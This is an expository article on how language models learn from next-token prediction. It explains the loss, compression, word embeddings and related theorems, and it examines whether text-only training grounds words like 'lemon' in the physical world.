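# Pretraining language models on unlabelled text and the grounding of language in the physical world

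## Models trained on unlabelled text, and the question about the world

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In pretraining, developers train the model to make these predictions on a huge body of unlabelled text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions. The resulting systems can translate, answer questions and write software. But a model trained only on text has never seen, touched or moved anything, and researchers disagree about whether its words are grounded, meaning connected in any way to the things they describe.

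### One sentence through training

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these units, each of which is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Common words tend to have their own entries, while a rarer word such as "lemony" may split into "lemon" and "y". Punctuation marks are tokens too, so "The cook squeezed a lemon over the fish." comes to nine tokens if every word stays whole. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave Google's model of that name a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

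The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses in all later calculations. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, used lists of 768 numbers for GPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2018. The numbers come from a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Before training the rows are random, so the row for "lemon" is no closer to the row for "lime" than to the row for "Tuesday". Any information in the finished table about lemons being yellow or sour comes from training.

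The embeddings then pass through a neural network, which consists of layers of multiplications and additions. The numbers that the network multiplies by are its weights. They include the embedding table, which makes up roughly 23 million of the 110 million weights in the smaller version of BERT. The layers mix information between positions, so that by the last layer the list of numbers at the word "a" reflects that a cook is squeezing something. GPT compares this final list with every row of the embedding table, and the better a row matches, the higher the probability it assigns to that row's token coming next. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, while a trained one might put a tenth of it on "lemon" and much of the rest on "lime", "bottle" and "sponge".

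The actual next token was "lemon". For every weight, the training program works out which way a small change would have raised the probability of "lemon", and shifts the weight a little in that direction. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which measures how improbable the model had made the true token. A single sentence changes the weights very little. Radford and colleagues trained GPT on 64 stretches of 512 tokens at a time, so each adjustment of its weights drew on about 33,000 predictions. The training went through more than 7,000 unpublished books a hundred times.

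In ordinary supervised learning, a person attaches the correct answer, called a label, to each training example. When a language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, the text itself supplies the answer. Radford and colleagues called this stage "unsupervised pre-training" because no person adds labels. Many researchers now prefer "self-supervised", which is more exact because the data contain a correct answer for every prediction.

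Predicting the next token is one way of making such exercises, and BERT uses another. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. When the blank falls on "lemon", the words "over the fish" make "sponge" much less likely, but GPT does not have those words when it predicts that token. BERT was also trained on pairs of sentences, to predict whether the second followed the first in the source, as it did in half the pairs, or came from a random place. A computer can produce the answers to millions of these exercises without an annotator. Next-token prediction became the standard objective for large language models because a model that predicts what comes next can also write, one token at a time.

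A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given "Translate into French: The cook squeezed a lemon over the fish", it may well produce another sentence to translate, as if continuing a page of exercises. Post-training adjusts the same weights further, using examples of instructions with good replies, people's judgements about which of two replies is better, and tasks whose results a program can check. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data from this stage alongside web pages, software code and prose in many languages.

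### From a dataset per task to one model

Before 2018, training a program to perform a language task usually required labelled examples of that task. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, annotators read pairs of sentences and marked each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, "the cook squeezed a lemon over the fish" entails "the cook had a lemon" and contradicts "nobody squeezed a lemon". One such dataset had 392,000 training pairs, another only about 2,500. Researchers did reuse embeddings learned from raw text, but these captured little beyond information about single words. With GPT and BERT, they reused the whole pretrained network. Radford and colleagues pretrained GPT once, then fine-tuned it by briefly continuing its training on the labelled examples for each task. It beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. BERT followed within months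 and set records on 11 tasks. Starting from the pretrained weights, Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors to reproduce any of their results. Each task still needed labelled examples and its own fine-tuned copy of the model. Radford and colleagues had already tried the pretrained GPT on four kinds of task without fine-tuning, and found that it had learned useful abilities. With GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI turned this into a general way of using a model, in which the user writes the task into the text, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues from there.

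### Text-only and multimodal models

GPT and BERT were trained only on text, with no images, sound or action. GPT was trained on novels, and BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, from which Devlin and colleagues removed the tables.

The flagship models of 2026 are multimodal, meaning that their developers train them on text and images, and sometimes on sound and video. This is now easier for outsiders to check because the European Union has developers publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers use a template to report the types of content and the size of each within broad ranges. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model in the highest bracket in every row, with more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million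 hours each of audio and video. The same figures apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the highest brackets for text and images, and no audio or video. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) already described the Gemini series as "natively multimodal".

Suppose someone asks GPT-6 Astra what colour the layer under a lemon's yellow skin is, and it answers "white". It could have learned this from cookbooks that mention the white pith, from photographs of cut lemons, or from a practice question written by an earlier model or a human expert for post-training. The answer doesn't show which. A flagship model's success is therefore no evidence that text alone would have been enough. Its mistakes are also poor evidence that text alone would not have been enough, since post-training may have disturbed something that pretraining got right. A claim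 about what can be learned from text has to be tested on a model trained only on text, preferably one whose post-training, if any, is also known. Many casual arguments about grounding ignore this and cite a chatbot trained on a billion images as proof of what can be learned from text.

The two labels also don't separate models cleanly. OpenAI states that audiovisual material entered the corpus through captions, transcripts, metadata or related text, so much of that million hours of video may have reached the model as words. Plain text, meanwhile, is full of descriptions of what people have seen, in captions, product descriptions and novels. Increasingly, it also contains the output of models that process images. Anthropic names vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, among the sources of the synthetic data for Claude Opus 5. A new text-only model trained on such output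 would indirectly learn some of what another model had learned from pictures. Models as old as BERT don't have this problem, but they are small. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, about one three-thousandth of 10 trillion tokens, and when such a small model gets a fact about lemons wrong, the cause may be its size rather than its lack of pictures.

### Three questions about a lemon

People who ask whether a language model "understands" what a lemon is may have any of three questions in mind.

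One question is about reference. When the model produces the word "lemon", does the word mean anything, and is it about lemons? This question includes the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols can mean something to a system that explains each one only with other symbols.

Another question is whether the model has accurate perceptual knowledge, such as how lemons look and feel and how much they weigh. It would need to represent that a lemon's colour is closer to a banana's than to a lime's, that its skin is waxy and dimpled, and that it is heavier than an egg.

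The remaining question is whether the model could act competently in the physical world. For example, if it were connected to a camera and a robot arm, could it find the lemon in a fruit bowl, pick it up without crushing it, and cut it in half?

Writers use "grounding" for all of these, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Even people can use a word to refer to something they have very little perceptual knowledge of. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review that compares language in humans and in AI models, cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's observation that a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech may still use the word "elm" correctly, because experts elsewhere in the community know the difference. Similarly, someone who has never come across a citrus fruit can ask a grocer whether lemons are in season, and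 the question is about lemons. Writers disagree about whether a language model belongs to the community in the sense that Putnam's argument needs.

Perceptual knowledge does not always require the matching sense. People born blind learn about the appearance of animals largely from language, and Xie and Alanwar report that their knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions, though they learn colour least well. A text-only model might also give the same answers as sighted people about a lemon's shape and size, although the parallel is loose because blind people can learn about a lemon by touch. Such a model would score well on perceptual knowledge, but a philosopher who holds that words refer only through contact with things could still consistently deny that its "lemon" refers to anything.

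A machine can handle objects competently without having words for them. One in a packing plant can use a colour sensor to send lemons down one chute and limes down another, though it contains no word for either fruit. Robots that take instructions in words can have a similar gap. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot control model that carried out the instructed task on 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. In scenes whose layout already identified a task, it never carried out the instructed one. The robot had the motor skill in both cases, but in those scenes the instruction had no influence on what it did. Conversely, a chef who has lost the use of both hands still knows what a lemon is and how heavy one feels. The chef's inability to cut a lemon doesn't show that the word "lemon" has lost its meaning, and the same inference is no better for a model without an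 arm.

The questions also call for different evidence. The question of reference depends largely on arguments about what meaning requires, and a benchmark score won't settle it for someone who thinks the benchmark measures the wrong thing. For perceptual knowledge, researchers can compare a model's answers with people's ratings of the same objects. For competence, they have to run trials, preferably with real objects. Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, reports evidence about both reasoning and competence in one of Google's current general-purpose models. Argon scored 87% on a benchmark of physical and spatial problems in three-dimensional settings. It also got a four-legged Spot robot with an arm to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away soda cans, practising in a simulation that it had built itself. Since Argon works from images as well as text, neither result shows how well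 it would have done with text alone.

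## What next-token prediction asks a model to learn

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights step by step to lower the cross-entropy loss. No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, but we can work out how a model that reached it would behave, and training pushes every model towards that behaviour.

### The loss and its floor

The loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. A model that gave the token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one that gave it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one that gave it 1 has a loss of zero. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over all predictions in a body of text.

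Suppose that in some large body of text "sour" follows the words "The lemon tasted" 70% of the time, "bitter" 20% and "sweet" 10%, and no other word ever does. These are the true probabilities, meaning true of the text: 70% is how often writers continue with "sour", which need not be the share of lemons that are sour. A model with exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.515 bits when "sour" comes, 2.322 when "bitter" comes and 3.322 when "sweet" comes. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.157 bits. Two other models do worse:

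| Probabilities for sour, bitter, sweet | Average loss (bits) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (the true ones) | 1.157 | 0 |
| 1/3 each | 1.585 | 0.428 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.014 | 0.857 |

The last model ranks the most common word first but still has a higher average loss than an even guess, because its loss is 6.6 bits in the three out of ten cases where a different word comes next.

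The figure of 1.157 bits is the entropy of the three-word distribution. It measures how unpredictable the next word is to someone who already knows the true probabilities. For any model, the loss is the sum of this entropy and a second quantity:

cross-entropy = entropy + divergence

−Σ p(w) log q(w) = −Σ p(w) log p(w) + Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the true probability of the word w, q(w) is the model's, and the sums run over all words. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the even guess it is 0.428 bits, the most that learning can remove from the loss. The entropy depends only on the text, so a model can lower its loss only by bringing its probabilities closer to the true ones. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora,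 2020) states as a proposition that, for every context that occurs in the text, only the true next-word distribution minimises the loss.

The training program processes one continuation at a time, without access to the figure 0.7, and raises or lowers the score that the model converts into each word's probability. When the model starts from the even guess, each "sour" raises the score of "sour" in proportion to 2/3, the probability the model gave to the other words. Each "bitter" or "sweet" lowers it in proportion to 1/3, the probability the model gave to "sour". Ten typical occurrences therefore produce a net increase proportional to 7 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3, or about 3.7. Once the model gives "sour" a probability of 0.7, the increases (7 × 0.3) and decreases (3 × 0.7) cancel, and the score stops changing on average.

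A real network can't match every distribution exactly, because it computes its probabilities from too few numbers. The smaller version of BERT computes 30,000 probabilities from a final 768 numbers. Saunshi and colleagues worked out what the best next-word model does under such a limit when the word embeddings are fixed. They found that the average of the embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, equals the average weighted by the true probabilities. If "sour" and "bitter" had the same embedding, the model would have to give them equal probabilities. It would do best with 0.45 each and 0.1 for "sweet", at a loss of 1.369 bits. The embeddings therefore determine which differences between words a model can express, and training can lower the loss by adjusting them.

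For real text nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers can measure only the sum of entropy and divergence. A model's loss is therefore an upper limit on how unpredictable the text is. Claude Shannon estimated this unpredictability by having people guess a text character by character, and concluded that it levels off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models. On web text the loss was under half a bit per character at about 10,000 characters of context and still falling, so text from several pages earlier was still improving the predictions. On poems the loss was higher and seemed to level off. When the researchers trained one of the four models themselves, its predictions from short contexts approached their final quality quickly, while those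 from long contexts improved much more slowly.

### Prediction as compression

The loss is measured in bits because it is also the length of the text when compressed using the model's predictions. Arithmetic coding, a compression method from the 1970s, can do this with any model that predicts the next token.

The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities. After "The lemon tasted", "sour" gets the stretch from 0 to 0.7, "bitter" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "sweet" from 0.9 to 1. If the word is "bitter", the coder keeps the stretch from 0.7 to 0.9 and divides it among the candidates for the next word. At the end of the text, it writes a binary fraction that lies inside the last interval. Each halving of the interval's width adds one binary digit, so a word with probability p adds −log₂ p digits, which is exactly its loss. The length of the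 whole file is within a bit or two of the total loss. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover every word.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, while the standard program gzip compressed it to 32.3%. But the receiver also needs the model, and the compressed text and weights together take up about 14 times as much space as the original text. For a file of this size, compressing text with the model is useful for measuring how well it predicts, but not for saving space.

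Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. This result does not establish that the model gained visual knowledge from words. Chinchilla predicted each byte of a patch from the earlier bytes of the same patch, and neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similarly bright. A general ability to continue a pattern of numbers could therefore account for the result, without any knowledge of what the photographs showed.

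The equivalence shows how wide the range of useful knowledge is. A model needs more bits to encode a text if it misses any regularity in it. After "17 × 24 =", for example, a model that can multiply needs almost no bits to encode "408", far fewer than a model that can't. Knowledge of spelling, grammar, the plot of a story and the taste of lemons saves bits in the same way, which is partly why what a model learns from prediction carries over to other tasks.

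### Filling a blank

BERT's fill-in-the-blank training uses the same cross-entropy loss, computed only at the positions picked for prediction. Devlin and colleagues used a random token instead of a blank at a tenth of those positions and kept the original token at another tenth, because the fine-tuning text would contain no blanks.

The lowest loss again belongs to a model that reproduces the true probabilities, but these are now the probabilities of a token given the words on both sides. Suppose that of a thousand sentences beginning "The lemon tasted", 700 continue with "sour", 100 with "sweet" and 200 with "bitter". If "like candy" follows "sour" one time in a hundred, "sweet" one time in ten and "bitter" never, it appears in 7 of the "sour" sentences and 10 of the "sweet" ones. Given "The lemon tasted ___, like candy", the best possible model therefore gives "sweet" a probability of 10/17,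 or 59%. A next-token model that has seen only "The lemon tasted" would give it 10%.

Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so the model can be used to compress a text or write one. BERT's predictions can't be multiplied this way to get the probability of a text, because each one also uses words that come later.

### Words that keep similar company

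Up to this point the words could have been arbitrary symbols. The arithmetic would not change if "lemon" were token number 4,127 and "sour" were token number 88. The model can learn something that resembles meaning because words with related meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. In the 1950s the American linguist Zellig Harris defined the distribution of a word as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs, and the British linguist J. R. Firth popularised the idea that the company a word keeps is a guide to its meaning.

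The hypothesis suggests counting how often words occur near each other. The invented counts below cover 100 appearances of each word on the left.

| | near "juice" | near "sour" | near "bought" | near "nail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | 36 | 37 | 25 | 2 |
| lime | 38 | 35 | 25 | 2 |
| hammer | 1 | 3 | 25 | 71 |

If each row is a point in space, the distance between "lemon" and "lime" is about 3, and the distance between "lemon" and "hammer" is about 85. A program can compute these distances without any information about fruit or tools.

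Raw counts give too much weight to words like "bought", which occur near everything. The usual remedy is to compare each count with the count expected by chance. Every column in this table adds up to 75, so the expected count is 25 in every cell. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the expected count. In base 2, it is 0.53 for "lemon" and "juice", 1.51 for "hammer" and "nail", and zero for any word paired with "bought".

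Only part of what the counts capture is meaning. "Sweet" and "sour" are close to opposites, but both fill the gap in "The lemon tasted ___", so a table of contexts places them near each other. Two words are close in such a table when they fit the same slots, as synonyms, opposites and the names of different citrus fruits all do.

### Embeddings as a compressed table

In 2013 a program called word2vec became popular for learning word embeddings from raw text. It seemed to work differently from counting. For every pair of nearby words in the text, it draws k random pairs as fakes, and it trains two embeddings, one for the word and one for its neighbour, to tell real pairs from fake ones. The larger the dot product of the two embeddings (multiply them entry by entry and add up), the higher the probability it assigns to the pair being real.

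In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out what this training converges to. For "lemon" and "juice", the table has 36 real pairs, and random drawing would produce 25k fake ones. The best estimate of the odds that such a pair is real is therefore 36 to 25k, and the dot product is the log of these odds, log(36/25) − log k. This is the PMI of the two words minus a constant. The same holds for every cell, so word2vec is implicitly factorising the PMI table, that is, finding two much smaller tables whose product reproduces it.

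The result is exact only when the embeddings have enough numbers for every dot product to vary independently. Otherwise word2vec approximates the table, fitting frequent pairs more closely. Levy and Goldberg trained it on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the full table would have 36 billion cells. With one fake pair per real pair, its objective was 7.4% from the optimum when each word had 1,000 numbers and 31.4% from it when each had 100. They also used the rows of the table itself as embeddings, after subtracting the constant and setting negative cells to zero. These did better than word2vec on two word-similarity tests and one of two analogy tests.

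Word2vec ignores word order and uses only a few words to either side, whereas GPT and its successors predict each token from all the text before it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a related result for these models, that concepts nobody labels appear as the main directions of variation in a table of which words follow which contexts.

### Wang's theorem

The statistician Shulei Wang proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) that a language model can predict tokens accurately only if the distances between its token embeddings follow the differences between the tokens' contexts. The proof covers both next-token and masked-token prediction.

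The measure of difference is the Hellinger distance H. Its square is 1 minus the overlap of two distributions, which is the sum of √(p × q) over all contexts, where p and q are the probabilities they give to a context. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no contexts in common. In the small table above, it is 0.02 between "lemon" and "lime" and 0.68 between "lemon" and "hammer". In the theorem, a context is all the text the model uses for its prediction, not just one nearby word.

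Let d be the ordinary distance between the embeddings of two tokens, p₁ and p₂ the frequencies of the tokens in the text, and ε the model's average divergence from the true distribution, the part of the loss that learning can remove. The theorem states that

√(1 − exp(−b²d²/8)) − δ ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²d²/8)) + δ, where δ = √(ε / min(p₁, p₂))

The constants b and B set the least and the most that the model's implied context distribution for a token can change when the token's embedding moves a given distance. Apart from the error δ, H lies between two curves that both rise with d, so two tokens must have distant embeddings if their contexts differ and close embeddings if their contexts are similar. If the prediction is perfect, tokens with identical contexts get identical embeddings, even if their meanings differ.

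The proof uses Bayes' rule. If we know how often each context occurs, a model's probabilities for each token after each context also determine the probability of each context given the token. Because the model computes its predictions by comparing a context's list of numbers with each token's embedding, these implied distributions over contexts form a family whose members differ only in the token's embedding. A standard formula then gives the Hellinger distance between any two of these distributions in terms of the embeddings. The error term accounts for the difference between the distributions the model implies and those in the text. It is larger for rare tokens because a model can be badly wrong about them and still have a low average loss.

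This error term is large in practice. In a vocabulary of 30,000, an average token makes up one part in 30,000 of the text. To bring δ down to 0.1 for such a token, ε would have to be about 0.0000003, and real models are almost certainly not that accurate. Wang says the result is unreliable for rare tokens. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on the two tokens being compared, and a real model may do much better.

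Wang's simulation suggests that it can. The artificial language had 48 tokens in 16 groups of three, and the tokens in a group were interchangeable, like perfect synonyms. The next token depended on the previous three. Wang trained small networks on 500,000 examples of a context and its next token, without any information about the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the Spearman correlation between the distance of two groups' embeddings and the difference of their contexts was 0.79, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. The match improved as the prediction error fell. In the better networks ε levelled off at 0.074, which for a token of average frequency makes δ about 1.9, more than the largest possible value of H. So the embeddings followed the contexts fairly well even though the theorem guaranteed nothing about a typical pair. Wang did not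 test large models trained on real language, so how far the result carries over to them is still open.

Wang's analysis assumes that the model learns from the true distribution of continuations after each context. "The lemon tasted" may occur often enough in a large corpus for its continuations to form a distribution, but a passage of two hundred words almost always occurs once, with a single continuation. A model could reach zero loss on such data by memorising every continuation, without placing similar contexts near each other. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this case with toy languages. In one, each of 800 inputs combined an arbitrary number with a shade such as dark red and a shape such as small circle, and the right answer was one of eight labels such as "red circle". Nothing in the data linked the label "red circle" to the label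 "red square". Early in training, the networks nonetheless grouped inputs by shared colour and shape. After thousands more passes through the data, the grouping weakened, and the networks, especially the larger ones, moved towards spacing all eight labels equally far apart.

The loss on the training examples doesn't require shared structure of this kind, so the structure must come from how networks learn. Large language models don't get near zero loss on their training text, so they presumably stay in the early phase where the structure survives, though experiments on toy languages can't show whether they do.

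### What the loss leaves out

Every quantity in the loss is a probability of some token given other tokens. The loss has no term for whether a sentence is true, whether "lemon" refers to lemons, or what lemons are like. These things affect it only when they change which token comes next.

Learning to predict text often teaches a model about the world. People write that lemons are sour because they have tasted them, and a model that predicts those people's sentences well has picked up something about lemons. But the loss rewards predicting what people write, even when they are wrong. If nine in ten sentences that begin "Bulls get angry when they see the colour" continue with "red", the best possible model gives "red" a probability of 0.9, although bulls react to the cape's movement rather than its colour. When the same words follow the opening pages of a textbook on animal vision, the true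 probabilities are different, and so are the best model's. To predict both kinds of text, a model has to keep track of who is likely to believe what, and it can do this without marking either belief as correct.

A language model's loss does not depend on facts that are never reflected in text. For example, if all lemons turned sweet tomorrow and nobody wrote about it, no model's loss would change.

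The loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, not on how it computes them. A network that represents lemons as acidic fruit would have the same loss on a text as an enormous list of phrases about lemons if both assigned the same probabilities to it. Their predictions would differ on a new sentence, because the list would have no entry for it.

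## Why learning to predict text helps with other language tasks

People use pretrained models to sort reviews, translate and answer questions, although the loss has no term for any of these tasks.

### A task as a sentence to complete

Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones using only a next-word model. They could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" straight after the review, but both are tiny because most reviews continue with an ordinary sentence. Saunshi and colleagues suggest adding "This movie is" to the end of the review, which makes adjectives likely, and then comparing the probabilities of "good" and "boring". For news articles, they suggest adding "This article is about".

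A more general version gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, such as a positive one for "good", a larger one for "amazing", a negative one for "boring" and zero for "the". A review's score is the sum of each word's probability times its weight, and the sign of the score gives the label. Saunshi and colleagues call a task *natural* if this method works with the true next-word probabilities. The definition has two parameters. B is the largest weight allowed, and τ is the average classification loss with the best allowed weights. One suitable loss is zero when a review scores at least 1 on the correct side, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The average of this loss is never smaller than the share of reviews mislabelled.

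For example, suppose that after a positive review and the words "This movie is", the true probability of "good" is 0.3 and that of "boring" is 0.1, and that these are swapped after a negative review. Weights of 5 on "good" and −5 on "boring" give a score of 1 for the positive review and −1 for the negative one, so the task is natural with τ = 0 and B = 5. Without "This movie is", the probabilities of the two words might be a hundred times smaller, and the weights would have to be a hundred times larger to give the same scores.

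The theorem is about a model whose cross-entropy loss is within ε of the lowest possible. If we use this model's probabilities instead of the true ones, then

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here γ measures how well the training text covers the texts in the task. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the training text, γ is 0.001.

The proof has three steps. First, errors in the model's probabilities can shift a review's score by at most B times the sum of their sizes over all words. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits the square of that sum to twice the divergence between the model's distribution and the true one, so the bound contains a square root. Third, the model's errors might all fall on film reviews, so the average divergence on reviews could be as large as ε/γ. To halve the bound on the extra loss, a developer has to cut ε to a quarter of its value.

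In the invented example, if γ were 1, the theorem would guarantee at most 10% errors once ε fell to 0.0002, measured with natural logarithms. If γ were 0.001, ε would have to fall to 0.0000002. No real model is likely to be that close to the minimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee much about any particular model. It does show why a lower loss should help with a class of tasks. Saunshi and colleagues also point out that real errors are probably spread more evenly than in the worst case.

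They also tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2, using sentences from film reviews followed by a prompt. A classifier using the probabilities of 30 or fewer chosen words labelled 85.4% of the sentences correctly, and one using one or two words per class labelled 79.1% correctly. Using all 768 numbers in the model's final list raised accuracy to 89.4%, and fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 92.3%. A few next-word probabilities therefore contain much of the information needed for the task. The theory does not fully explain why the 768 numbers do better.

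Saunshi and colleagues deliberately left out the network's architecture and how training finds its weights, because no adequate theory of either exists. The theorem covers only tasks that a weighted sum of next-word probabilities can solve, which excludes a mathematics problem that takes twenty steps. It also assumes that the words following a review differ according to the reviewer's opinion.

### Hidden causes

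Whether a reviewer liked a film affects the words throughout the review and in whatever follows it. The topic, language and type of document also influence many words at once. To predict text well, a model has to use earlier words as evidence about these causes, and the labels that people want models to assign usually depend on the same causes.

*Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2022) answers this question for artificial text generated by a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves through unseen states and produces one word from each. Suppose there are two states, "liked the film" and "disliked the film". In the first, the next adjective is "good" 60% of the time, and in the second, 10%. If a perfect predictor gives "good" a probability of 50% after some review, the probability x that the reviewer liked the film must satisfy 0.6x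 + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.5, so x is 0.8. Anyone who knows the two percentages can therefore calculate the probability of each hidden state from the predictor's output, even though the predictor never had any labels.

Wei and colleagues proved that this works for any number of states, as long as no state's word probabilities are a weighted sum of those of other states. A third state, "mixed feelings", would break this condition if its probability for every word were halfway between those of the other two. A prediction of 35% for "good" could then mean either that the reviewer has mixed feelings or that they are equally likely to have liked or disliked what they reviewed, and no calculation could distinguish the two.

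The condition also requires no more hidden states than words in the vocabulary, which Wei and colleagues consider unrealistic. They weakened it by adding prompt tuning, a method that trains a list of numbers placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In their proof, these numbers shift the predictions towards the states that matter for the task, so only those states need distinguishable word probabilities. In experiments on artificial text, prompt tuning did well under the weaker condition, while a classifier trained on the model's outputs alone did poorly. The proofs assume text from a process much simpler than any human writer and a model that fills in blanks perfectly, which BERT does not. They give a possible source of naturalness but don't show that real film reviews have it.

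Sang Michael Xie and three other researchers proposed a similar explanation in 2021 for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from worked examples in its input without any change to its weights. A text that begins "lemon: yellow, lime: green, cherry:" is most likely a list of fruits and their colours, so a good predictor gives "red" a high probability. On this account, the model uses the examples to infer what kind of document it is processing, while its ability to name the colour of a cherry comes from pretraining.

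### Tasks that the text already contains

In-context learning is less surprising given that the training text is full of documents that pair the input of a language task with its output. A bilingual cookbook gives each recipe in two languages, a forum thread has a question followed by answers, and a scientific article opens with a summary. To predict the French version of a recipe from the English one, a model has to translate.

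Even obscure tasks appear in web text. People on puzzle forums hide spoilers with rot-13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimated that rot-13 is about 60 times as common in web text as the same code with a shift of two, although the two are equally hard to decode. If a model learns tasks from examples in its training text, it should do better on the common version, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did. The same held for arithmetic. A person who can multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, can also multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 for the first calculation but gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 for the second.

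### How much comes from pretraining

When Radford and colleagues fine-tuned GPT in 2018, the value of pretraining was easy to see because each task had only a modest number of labelled examples. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) report that pretraining in that period gave gains of up to 20% over training on the labelled examples alone. Post-training has since grown to hundreds of billions of tokens, about as many as GPT-3's pretraining used, so it is no longer obvious how much of a current model's ability comes from each stage.

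According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), post-training cannot bring out a capability that pretraining did not provide. The best argument for this concerns reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the successful ones. If every attempt fails, training has no successful tokens to make more likely. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a study of small models for phones and similar devices, researchers gave a pretrained model 16 tries at each problem. The number of problems it solved this way but not with its most likely answer helped predict how well it would do after post-training.

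Wang gives a mathematical version of the argument. A well-pretrained model puts most of its probability on a small set of plausible next tokens, so post-training only has to choose among these. Wang bounds how far the post-trained model can fall short of the best reward, and the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of plausible tokens instead of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 20 plausible tokens in a vocabulary of 30,000, the logarithm is 3.0 instead of 10.3.

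Hassid and colleagues tested how much a model can learn without pretraining. They took four sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, and started each from random weights, from weights that they had pretrained briefly on general web text, and from the developers' fully pretrained weights. They then trained every model on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions to either mathematics or programming problems. These are the results for the largest size, with 14 billion weights, as the percentage of attempts that were correct:

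| Pretraining | School-competition problems (MATH-500) | Harder mathematics competitions | Programming contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| 10 billion tokens | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| 18 trillion tokens | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

A model that had never seen ordinary prose solved half of the programming problems. Less than a thousandth of the usual pretraining closed 84% of the remaining gap on the harder mathematics competitions, though it made the smallest model's results slightly worse.

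Much of the disagreement between this result and the view that pretraining sets the limit is over what counts as pretraining. The worked solutions are text, and the models learned from them by next-token prediction, the same objective as in pretraining. Other pretrained language models often write such solutions. The experiment shows that 100 billion tokens of closely relevant text can replace most of 18 trillion tokens of general text, if the goal is to solve problems of that kind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A model pretrained only on error-free solutions to mathematics problems did not learn to correct its own errors, and a short post-training stage was too late to teach it. Fine-tuning worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining, which amounts to more pretraining.

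The replacement was also narrow. Models trained on mathematics solutions did poorly at programming, and models trained on programming solutions did poorly at mathematics, whether or not they had been pretrained. Hassid and colleagues chose two fields that require little knowledge of the world, and left out reinforcement learning, which they say needs a pretrained model to start from. A model trained only on mathematics solutions has had no chance to learn facts such as who wrote *Hamlet* or that lemons are sour.

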